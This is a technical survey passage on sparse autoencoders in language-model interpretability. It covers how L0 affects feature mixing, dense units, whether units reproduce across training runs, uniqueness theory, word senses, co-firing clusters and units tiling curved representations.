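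Training can move an SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. In a smaller example with two concepts present on average, the researchers started with the correct dictionary and set L0, the average number of active units, to 1.8. During training, each unit still took on positive amounts of concepts that tended to occur with its own and negative amounts of concepts that tended not to. In a language model, a unit for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

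Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lowest error. When L0 is too low, this comparison favours a dictionary that mixes features over a correct one.

Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many units remained correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every unit. Starting too high was easier to fix. When L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE learned the correct concepts, but when it rose from 2 to 11, many units stayed wrong.

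Nobody knows how many concepts a real activation vector contains, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of mixing. Units that contain parts of the same concepts have more similar directions. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine similarity between directions was lowest at the correct L0. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few units also performed best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

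The measure is more useful for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best L0, because the similarity sometimes barely changes over a wide range of L0 values. There may also be no single best value, since in one SAE with an L0 of 750, some units seemed to have become purer while others had become more mixed.

Other evidence favours lower L0 values. In the first-letter experiments, the units had their highest F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Smith and colleagues also found that interpretability scores, weighted by firing rate, fell as L0 rose for nearly all the SAEs they tested. These scores measure how well a description predicts a unit's activations, so they may not detect small amounts of other concepts in the unit's direction. The best L0 seems to depend on the concept and on how researchers want to use the units.

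A strong penalty on the number of active units can also merge a family of related concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, model each child as a shared parent direction plus a detail of size α. If k children are present, an SAE can rebuild the input exactly with k units, at a penalty of λk, or use one parent unit, at a penalty of λ and an error of α²k. The parent unit is cheaper when

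λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two children and 1.25 for five, so merging is favored more when more children occur together. The researchers also call this absorption, although here the children's units disappear and the parent's remains. In artificial data, trained TopK SAEs switched near the predicted threshold in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real language model is less direct, and it is unclear how often one activation vector contains several such children.

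### Units that fire on many tokens

Researchers call a unit dense if it fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. Few recognisable topics are that common, and the examples that activate a dense unit often seem unrelated. Anthropic's researchers often assumed that such activity was noise (*Circuits Updates*, 2025).

The argument that dense units are training artefacts starts with the sparsity penalty. Mean L0 is the sum of the units' firing rates, so an L0 penalty is the same for one unit that fires on half of all tokens as for 50 units that each fire on 1 percent.

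Smith and colleagues therefore added a term to the penalty that grows with the square of each unit's firing rate. In a simple version, a unit with firing rate p contributes p + p²/p₀, where p₀ is the firing rate at which the two terms are equal. If p₀ is 0.1, a unit that fires on half of all tokens contributes 3, while 50 units that each fire on 1 percent of tokens contribute 0.55 in total. In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty removed nearly all the dense units with a modest increase in reconstruction error. Interpretability scores weighted by firing rate stayed about the same or improved.

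These results show that an SAE can work without dense units, but those units may still have been meaningful. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may split each dense unit into several less active ones that are just as hard to interpret. They are also unsure whether removing dense units is the right goal.

The strongest evidence against the view that dense units are training artefacts comes from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers identified the dense units of an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the space spanned by those units' directions from the activation vectors, and trained a new SAE on what remained. Almost no dense units formed, though they should have reappeared if they were purely a product of the training method. Dense units still formed when the researchers instead removed the space spanned by an equal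 number of less active units. Both results held for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 units.

Dense units also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Since unit activations cannot be negative, an SAE needs two units to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Most units that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens had such a partner.

Sun and colleagues found several kinds of information in dense units.

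- Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- In early layers, some distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in".
- In the last layer, some raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- Others affect how confident the model is in its next-token prediction, with little direct effect on which token it favours.
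- One pair largely follows the first principal component of the activation vectors.

This information is relevant to a large share of tokens, so it makes sense that the units representing it are often active. For example, a model always needs to track roughly where it is in a sentence to predict when the sentence will end.

Another group of units seems to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of opposite units distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. The researchers increased one unit or the other while the model wrote a continuation, then asked a second model which unit's examples the result resembled. When the examples came from the same text, the answer was unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases for the best pairs, compared with 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts.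 These units may represent whichever topic is current, in which case a fixed label such as "healthcare" would be wrong.

Work on a related tool also suggests that many dense units are meaningful. Anthropic examined the ten most active units in a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of a model's MLP blocks instead of reconstructing its own input. The researchers found plausible interpretations for six, including units for newlines and commas. They had expected a transcoder with 30 million units to split such common concepts into narrower ones.

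The retraining experiment shows that dense units come from something in the activation vectors, but it doesn't show that each unit represents one concept. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense units they studied and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer concepts. Because dense units are often active together, different sets of directions can reconstruct the same space equally well. An earlier study, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points recovered the same dense space but divided it into different units.

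## Whether different autoencoders find the same units

Units that aren't dense also change between training runs. Two SAEs trained on the same activation vectors from different random starting weights can learn different units and still reconstruct the vectors about equally well. If an SAE gives only one of many good descriptions of the vectors, a claim such as "this model has a direction for Arabic script" is partly about one training run. Theorists have worked out when a sparse description is unique, and experimenters have counted how many units reappear when the starting weights, the SAE's width or the training data changes.

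### When a sparse code is unique

Many combinations of 4,096 directions add up to the same 512 numbers, but a limit on the number of active units can leave only one. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k active units, produce the same vector. Subtracting one code from the other leaves a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. If no such combination exists, every vector has at most one code with k or fewer active units. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses this condition to explain how an SAE could recover concepts that a network has compressed into fewer dimensions.

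In the toy case with three directions 120 degrees apart, any two directions are independent, but the three sum to zero. The condition therefore holds for one active unit and fails for two. For example, d₁ + d₂ is the same vector as −d₃. An SAE avoids this particular ambiguity because its activations cannot be negative.

A stricter test uses only the overlap between pairs of directions. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends a classical result that codes with K active units are unique if every overlap is below 1/(2K − 1). The limit is 1/3 for two active units but only 0.016 for 32. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.018, so large dictionaries will usually fail the test. Their codes may still be unique, because the limit is set for the worst possible combination of directions.

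Both conditions assume that the dictionary is already known, whereas an SAE has to learn it. As Zhao points out, a reconstruction loss cannot reliably separate concepts that always occur together. Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions and always occur together, each with a strength between 1 and 2. A dictionary with the directions A and B rebuilds every input exactly with two active units, and so does one with the blended directions 2A + B and A + 2B. For an input aA + bB, the blended units need activations of (2a − b)/3 and (2b − a)/3, which are never negative in this range. Once rescaled to length 1, the blended directions need about 25 percent less total activation than A and B, so an L1 penalty would favour them.

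An input that contains only A, at strength 1, distinguishes the two dictionaries. To represent it, the blended units would need activations of 2/3 and −1/3, but activations can't be negative. Learning the right dictionary therefore depends on training data in which the concepts appear separately, or at least in varied combinations.

### Recovery when concepts are extremely rare

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified SAE with no biases or sparsity penalty, in which each unit's template equals its direction. It assumes that concepts occur independently and that no two concepts' directions have a positive overlap. The paper proves that, as the probability that any given concept is absent approaches 1, a dictionary of the true directions achieves the lowest loss, and the activations equal the concepts' strengths. If there are exactly as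 many units as concepts, no other dictionary does as well.

Recovery works in this limit because almost every input that contains any concept contains just one, so no other concept interferes with it. Even if each concept is rare, inputs can still contain several when there are many concepts. If 10,000 independent concepts each occur on 0.1 percent of tokens, the average token contains ten of them, and only about one token in 2,000 contains fewer than two.

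Cui and colleagues also give small examples of what goes wrong when several concepts occur together. In one, a two-dimensional vector holds three concepts, two of which have opposite directions.

| Concept | Direction | True strength | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

The activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE rebuilds it exactly. But it gives the strongest concept an activation of 0.2 instead of 1.0, which is lower than the first concept's 0.5, and it gives the third concept 0 instead of 0.8. The dictionary is correct, so only the activations are wrong. No other encoder could correct them from this vector alone, because strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 in opposite directions produce the same vector as strengths of 0.2 and 0.

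Cui and colleagues tried to improve recovery when concepts are less rare by giving less weight in the reconstruction error to the entries of the activation vector that mix the most concepts. This reweighting made units more monosemantic in their experiments, but it cannot restore information that the vector has lost.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, allow many concepts to be present at once. Their starting postulate is a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that there is a dictionary of M directions, which they call atoms, with two properties:

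- Every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K atoms, with strengths that are never negative.
- No combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out.

The second property rules out the opposite directions in the example above.

The first theorem also needs a richness condition. Every set of K atoms must occur together on some inputs, and their strengths must vary enough that those inputs do not all fall into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. Without this condition, another dictionary could rely on some combinations never occurring, or on strengths always rising and falling together. The nine-unit SAE with a unit for "blue square" did this, because every input in that example had one shape and one colour in fixed proportions. The condition is an idealisation, because no finite set of inputs can satisfy it when K is 2 or more. Each input lies on a line through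 the origin, so a finite number of these one-dimensional slices contains them all.

Under these conditions, the theorem implies that any dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly must sometimes use at least K active units. If it has fewer directions than the atomic dictionary, it must sometimes use at least 2K. If it has the same number of directions and the same limit on active units, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order. The theorem does not rule out a larger dictionary with K or more active units.

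Real SAEs probably have fewer units than there are atoms, and they reconstruct vectors only approximately. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. It requires that

- whenever one atom is present, any other given atom is absent at least some minimum share of the time,
- the strengths of the atoms present are spread over their whole range, and
- the SAE uses up to K active units and has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible.

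An SAE with m units then recovers every atom whose frequency p satisfies

p ≥ C · T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant that depends on how accurate the recovery has to be. Recovering an atom means having a unit with almost the same direction, which also fires on almost the same inputs if a suitable threshold is applied.

The proof first shows that if the SAE accurately rebuilds inputs containing a particular set of K atoms, some set of K units must span nearly the same subspace. It then compares sets that share an atom. For example, the plane spanned by A and B and the plane spanned by A and C meet only along A's direction, so the units used for both planes must include one for A. This step fails if A never occurs without B.

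The guarantee is weak in practice. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of m. Widening an SAE 32-fold, from 4,096 to 131,072 units, would multiply that number by less than six. But Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on simulated data recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

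A third theorem extends the result to families in which a parent atom always occurs with one of two children. A wide enough SAE has a unit that fires for the parent and one for each child. This is consistent with the earlier absorption example because the two assume different strengths. In that example, parent and child always had a strength of 1, so the parent's unit could fall to exactly zero when both were present. The theorem allows the child to be stronger than the parent, in which case the same arrangement would require the parent's unit to have a negative activation.

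### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that common atoms should reappear in wider SAEs and in SAEs trained on other data. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, mainly for search and comparison, so the results may not apply to the vectors that a text-generating language model computes for each token. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on about 90 million texts, raising k from 32 to 128 for wider SAEs.

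The researchers counted two units as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each unit could have only one partner. In the SAEs with 4,096 units, 73 percent of the units for Gemini and 69 percent for Nemotron had a match in all five wider SAEs. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 60 percent for Gemini and 66 percent for Nemotron.

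Next, they trained SAEs with 16,384 units on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 percent of units had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. For principal components, the share was at most 15 percent and usually close to zero. One collection contained all the others, so some SAE pairs had overlapping training data, but the overlap gave the principal components the same advantage.

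The third test was a search for parent and child categories among word prefixes, places and species. On average, single units identified these categories best in the SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 units. In a few cases, a parent unit got worse at identifying its category as the SAE grew, then improved again. The table shows how often the unit for words starting with "a" fired on words with four longer prefixes.

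| Units in the SAE | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate units covered "ab", "ap" and "as", and each unit's direction contained some of the general "a" direction. The largest SAE had both the general unit and the specific units.

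The recovery may have come from the number of active units rather than from width. The largest SAE had four times as many active units, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same number. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active units, which agrees with the evidence from *Sparse but Wrong* that a low L0 mixes concepts. This would also explain how Chanin and colleagues could find absorption in every SAE they tested without contradicting the third theorem.

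A narrow SAE can also combine only loosely related atoms in one unit. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 units, one unit fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the widest SAE had separate units for these.

### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired the units of two SAEs by the similarity of their directions and, separately, by the similarity of their templates. They counted a unit as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

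By this rule, two TopK SAEs with about 131,000 units, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their units. Two SAEs with about 33,000 units, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the units in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Units without a match had lower interpretability scores on average, but many had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its paired unit in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to fire on fragments of words. One training run can therefore miss a recognisable concept that another run finds.

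In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 units and k = 64. For each unit, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a unit with a similar direction, again using a threshold of 0.7. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75 percent of them. About 52 percent of units reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent.

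### Whether the results conflict

The 70 percent from Peng and colleagues is for SAEs with 4,096 units, and the 30 percent from Paulo and Belrose is for SAEs with 32 times as many, so the two figures do not necessarily support opposite views of SAEs. Peng and colleagues also trained pairs of Gemini SAEs with different seeds, which allows a more direct comparison.

| Model | Units | Units matched across seeds | What had to match |
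|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini embeddings (Peng and colleagues) | 512 | 92% | Directions |
| Gemini embeddings (Peng and colleagues) | 4,096 | 87% | Directions |
| GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | 75% | Directions |
| Gemini embeddings (Peng and colleagues) | 32,768 | 54% | Directions |
| Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | 42% | Directions and templates |
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | about 131,000 | 30% | Directions and templates |

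Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in autoencoder width. At 32,768 units, the Gemini and Pythia results differ by only 12 percentage points, and the Pythia figure comes from a stricter rule. Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, found that requiring each unit to have its own partner, rather than letting several units share one, makes almost no difference.

The number of matched units also rose, which the percentages don't show. In the Gemini SAEs, it grew from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856 as the width increased. Even 30 percent of 131,000 units is about 39,000. The results are therefore compatible with a growing set of units that most SAEs find, as the recovery principle predicts, and an even faster-growing set that varies between runs, which the principle doesn't cover.

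In some studies, though not all, units that fire more often are also more likely to reappear in other SAEs, which further supports the theory. Peng and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 units and compared units that persisted in every wider SAE with units that did not. In 80 to 92 percent of random pairs with one unit of each kind, the persistent unit fired more often. In GPT-2, units that reappeared in nearly every SAE fired on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.18 percent for those that almost never reappeared.

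Paulo and Belrose found that their rarest units tended to have no match, but a considerable number of units that fired more often than the typical shared unit also had none. The recovery principle does not explain these frequent, unmatched units, some of which may be dense units.

With TopK SAEs on GPT-2, raising the number of active units, k, from 32 to 80 increased the share of units that almost never reappeared from 5 to 12 percent. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement at higher k. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were much more consistent. With an average of 62 active units, only 0.3 percent of their units almost never reappeared, but these SAEs explained 83 percent of the variance in the activation vectors, compared with 89 percent for TopK SAEs with k = 64. The consistency of ReLU SAEs helps explain why earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 found that more than 90 percent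 of units were shared.

Consistency alone does not show that units are correct. Absorption and hedging lower the loss, so two SAEs can easily learn the same absorbed or mixed unit. A low k may make this more likely, because it encourages blended units and leaves fewer ways to divide the vector. The k that gives the most reproducible units may therefore not be the one that best separates concepts.

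The two groups still disagree about what to expect from larger SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the loss and regard an SAE's units as one useful way of dividing up the activation space. Peng and colleagues expect wider SAEs with a suitable k to recover more and more atoms. Their theorem assumes that training comes close to the best possible loss, which seed experiments alone cannot confirm. A sharper test would check whether the concepts found in only some 131,000-unit SAEs appear in all SAEs that are many times wider.

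### How much data reproducible units need

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared their units with those of an SAE trained on 500 million, using the same rule as Paulo and Belrose. The results below are for Gemma 2 2B.

| Training vectors | BatchTopK units shared with the full-data SAE | ReLU units shared with the full-data SAE |
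|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to that of the full-data SAE with 5 million vectors and closer with 25 million. Automated interpretability scores did not rise consistently with more data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its inputs well, with units that seem meaningful, long before its units are reproducible. These results support the call for more attention to consistency in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026).

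Even with 5 million vectors, the two pairings agreed on a partner for only 67 percent of the BatchTopK units. Such a partner can be a poor match. In one ReLU example, the partner of a unit for the word "average" fired on mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Whether a unit counts as shared therefore depends heavily on the cosine threshold.

Independent runs may agree less than these figures indicate. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching units have the same index number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of units, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about comparisons between Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from the same seed.

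More data does not remove the differences completely. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the units of SAEs trained on less data approach those of the full-data SAE as the total amount of data grows, but only if the loss has a single best dictionary and training finds it, and more data guarantees neither condition. On GPT-2, the share of units that almost never reappeared fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens.

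### Unstable units in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that the units that change between runs are different descriptions of the same part of the activation space, rather than noise. In each SAE, they took the directions of the units that almost never reappeared and found the subspace that best captured them. The subspace from one SAE also captured the unstable directions of other SAEs well, although the individual directions did not match. The unstable directions were also less spread out than the stable ones, with an effective number of dimensions about 59 to 65 percent of the total available, compared with 80 percent for the stable directions.

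An experiment with artificial data shows how this can happen. The researchers built 32-entry vectors, each combining eight of 100 known directions. Eighty directions were spread over the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Units for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the same low-dimensional region.

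The uniqueness condition explains this result. Any three directions in a plane can be combined to cancel out, so a vector in the plane has many sparse codes, and an SAE can describe it with whichever directions it learns. The atomic theory rules out such cases by assuming that no small set of atoms comes close to cancelling. Real activation vectors may satisfy that assumption for some concepts and violate it for others, which would produce both stable and unstable units in the same SAE. However, the unstable subspace in GPT-2 has far more than two dimensions, and Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable unit arises this way.

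Unstable units also contribute less to the reconstruction. The researchers switched off random sets of stable and unstable units, making the unstable sets four times as large because unstable units fire less often. Removing the stable units did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's next-token predictions. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable units were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for stable units.

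Researchers can use this difference to build a more reproducible dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, an SAE built from these directions reconstructed activation vectors almost as well as an ordinary one. The further training made some of its directions less reproducible, so some directions that vary between runs seem to help with reconstruction.

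## What the set of active units shows about meaning

Each token typically activates dozens of an SAE's units at once, so a researcher who wants to know how a model represents a word in context has to interpret the whole active set, even when the units reappear in most training runs. One way to check an interpretation is to change a text's meaning while keeping its wording, or the reverse, and see which units' activations change.

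### Same word, different senses

If active units reflect meaning, the word "space" should activate different units in a sentence about astronauts and in one about the gap between someone's teeth. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different senses in the other half. For each pair, the paper checked whether the word's most active unit was the same in both sentences. These are the results for a public SAE for GPT-2 Small.

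| | Same strongest unit | Different strongest units |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense (556 pairs) | 94% | 6% |
| Different senses (556 pairs) | 62% | 38% |

The strongest unit usually stayed the same when the sense did, but also in most pairs where the sense changed. Using this unit to test whether two senses match gave the correct answer for 66 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With public SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, the test was correct for only 51 and 52 percent of pairs, respectively.

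When the strongest unit does change, the difference can be meaningful. The researchers multiplied each unit's contribution by the matrix that turns activation vectors into next-token scores, to see which tokens' scores it raised most. For outer space, the top tokens included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the gap between teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", although "shuttle" still ranked sixth.

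Two uses of a word can share a strongest unit even if the SAE distinguishes their senses. That unit may respond to the word "space" in any sense, while weaker units, which the test ignores, indicate the sense. Minegishi and colleagues also compared the activations of all units. When a word had different senses in two contexts, these activations were less similar than the original activation vectors. But the comparison covered only pairs with different senses, and sparse activations might be just as dissimilar when the sense is the same.

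The researchers also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 Small and ranked the activation rules by F1. F1 is high if sentences that use a word in the same sense share a strongest unit and sentences that use it in different senses don't. At layer 4, ReLU scored 0.76, the best JumpReLU SAE 0.67 and the best TopK SAE 0.66. At layer 6, ReLU scored 0.75, TopK 0.63 and JumpReLU 0.62. An SAE whose strongest unit never changed would score 0.67, so only ReLU did clearly better. The ranking may not hold for typical SAEs, because these were unusually dense. The ReLU SAE had an L0 of 531 and the JumpReLU SAEs had more than 700, whereas many public SAEs have fewer than 100.

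From about layer 6 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, different senses of a word increasingly had different strongest units. In the study, "specificity" means the share of different-sense pairs whose strongest units differ, not how specific a single unit is to its concept. The rise makes sense because a word such as "space" enters the model as the same vector in every sentence, apart from its position, and the attention blocks add information from the surrounding words layer by layer.

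However, specificity would be almost 1 if an SAE's strongest unit were random, so it also rises when the strongest unit becomes less consistent. For ReLU SAEs, the share of same-sense pairs with the same strongest unit fell from 0.90 at layer 4 to 0.81 at layer 6. Some of the rise in specificity may therefore be unrelated to word senses.

### Different words, same meaning

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports that the Golden Gate Bridge unit in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on images of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. A unit has one fixed template, so the model's activation vectors for the words and for the picture must have something in common.

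Other units in the same model responded to what a program does rather than how it looks. One fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Another fired on the names of functions that add numbers. It fired on "bar" when the program defined it as addition, but not when the program defined it as multiplication. It also fired when "bar" only called another function that did the adding. These hand-picked examples show that units for abstract concepts exist, but not how much of a typical active set they make up.

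A more systematic test measures the overlap between the active sets of a text and its translation. The overlap is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If each text activates 60 units and they share 20, then 100 units are active in at least one text, and the overlap is 20 percent. This figure must be compared with a baseline, because some units fire on almost any text, even on the random tokens in *LangFIR*.

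In September 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the overlap in active units between translations grew with the length of the text. They considered two explanations. The overlap might come mainly from activations unrelated to meaning, such as those of units that track position. Or the model might build a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more context.

To find out, the researchers compared single sentences from matching English and French paragraphs. The sets of active units overlapped more for the last sentences than for the first, although the last sentences were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the overlap was lower for the last sentences than for the first. This supports the second explanation, since units that ignore meaning should have changed the overlap in the same way for matching and unrelated paragraphs. The researchers describe the work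 as preliminary.

Translations can also help separate units that reflect meaning from those that reflect wording. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) put the same text through the same SAEs in English, French and Simplified Chinese. Many active units responded to surface cues such as syntax, and combining the languages isolated units that corresponded more closely to meaning. The dataset was small, and the paper says the result needs validation.

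Some concepts are specific to one language, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports in its title, so units that differ between translations are not necessarily errors. We expect a French sentence about football to activate the same football units as its English translation, along with other units that mark it as French.

### Units that fire together

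Some units are easier to understand as a group. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for units that tend to fire on the same token in SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both units fired by the number on which at least one did. They then removed the links between the lowest-scoring pairs until no connected cluster had more than 200 units.

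One cluster of units in Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One unit, the hub, is active in all of these phrases, while others distinguish "one of", "some of" and "all of". Phrases for intermediate amounts activate both the "some of" and "all of" units, and the units' relative strength follows the amount. The "some of" unit is stronger for "many of", and the "all of" unit for "almost all of".

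A cluster of eight units in the first layer of GPT-2 Small responds to the days of the week. Seven fire on one day each. The eighth, the hub, looks like a second unit for Tuesday when examined alone. But when it fires with the unit for another day, it indicates that the token has no space before it, as in "Friday" rather than " Friday". A researcher who labelled the hub from its strongest examples would therefore misinterpret it on six of the seven days.

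Units can also fire together when a phrase is ambiguous. In GPT-2 Small, "how" activates one unit strongly in a question such as "How did you guys meet?" and another in a phrase about degree, such as "how difficult this issue is". The phrase "how I train you" could be part of a question or a statement, and it activates several units in the cluster. Clarke and colleagues suggest that such mixtures may represent the model's uncertainty about the meaning. But the same units would also fire if the model treated these phrases as a blend of the two uses, so the active set doesn't show which explanation is correct.

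The researchers looked through the clusters for ones they could interpret, so these examples may not be typical. Clusters became smaller and rarer as SAEs became wider, which suggests that many arise because a narrow SAE has only broad units to combine. Yet some groups of related units persist in very wide SAEs, because the property they represent is continuous.

### One unit for each stretch of a curve

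The activations of the days-of-the-week cluster form a ring, with the days in order. A single direction cannot represent every position on a ring, because moving along a straight line never leads back to the starting point. An SAE therefore needs several units to cover the ring.

Four units are enough for a circle in a plane, if they point up, down, left and right. But an L1 penalty favours using more. If n directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the SAE can rebuild any point exactly from the two nearest directions. The average total activation it needs is

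tan(δ/2) / (δ/2)

where δ is the angle between neighbouring directions, in radians.

| Units | Angle between neighbours | Arc on which each unit fires | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 180° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 90° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 30° | 1.01 |

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, which is a simple manifold (a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent). With more units, each unit fired on a shorter arc and the penalty fell, though by less and less. Covering the circle this way, which researchers call tiling, reduced the loss slightly, and dozens of units could be useful before the loss levelled off. Each unit in such a solution responds to one stretch of the curve, and its neighbours respond to the adjoining stretches.

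*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with 10 million units, and found ten units whose activity depended smoothly on this count. One fired at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider for larger counts. For most counts, two of the ten units were active.

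The researchers also averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95 percent of their variance. The ten units reconstruct this curve well, though the reconstruction has slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues compare the units to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal, such as a mouse, is in a particular place.

The researchers regard the units and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The units are easier to discover, because an SAE or crosscoder finds them without being told what to look for. The curve is simpler once researchers know it exists. Describing a single quantity as many separate units and interactions makes the model look more complicated than it is. The researchers call this added complexity a "complexity tax".

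Similar units appear in other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports SAE units whose activity rises and falls with position in a line, and notes that automatically generated labels often miss this role. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tested four other ordered quantities, such as bracket depth and indentation, in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models. Curves tiled by units appeared when the current token determined the quantity, but not when the model had to combine information from several positions or extract it from the meaning of the text. This cannot be a general rule, since units also track the number of characters in a line, which depends on earlier tokens.

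Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements (manifolds) of ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE on the model and measured how many units it took to reconstruct each manifold. Each manifold lies in a space with few dimensions, so a few units could in principle be enough, but adding units well beyond that number kept improving the reconstruction because the SAEs spread each manifold over many partly redundant units.

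For example, such units can combine to represent a year. Most of the SAEs had units for a year's last digit, each of which fired on every tenth year, and units for the decade. The active set for 1987 might therefore include one unit for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s.

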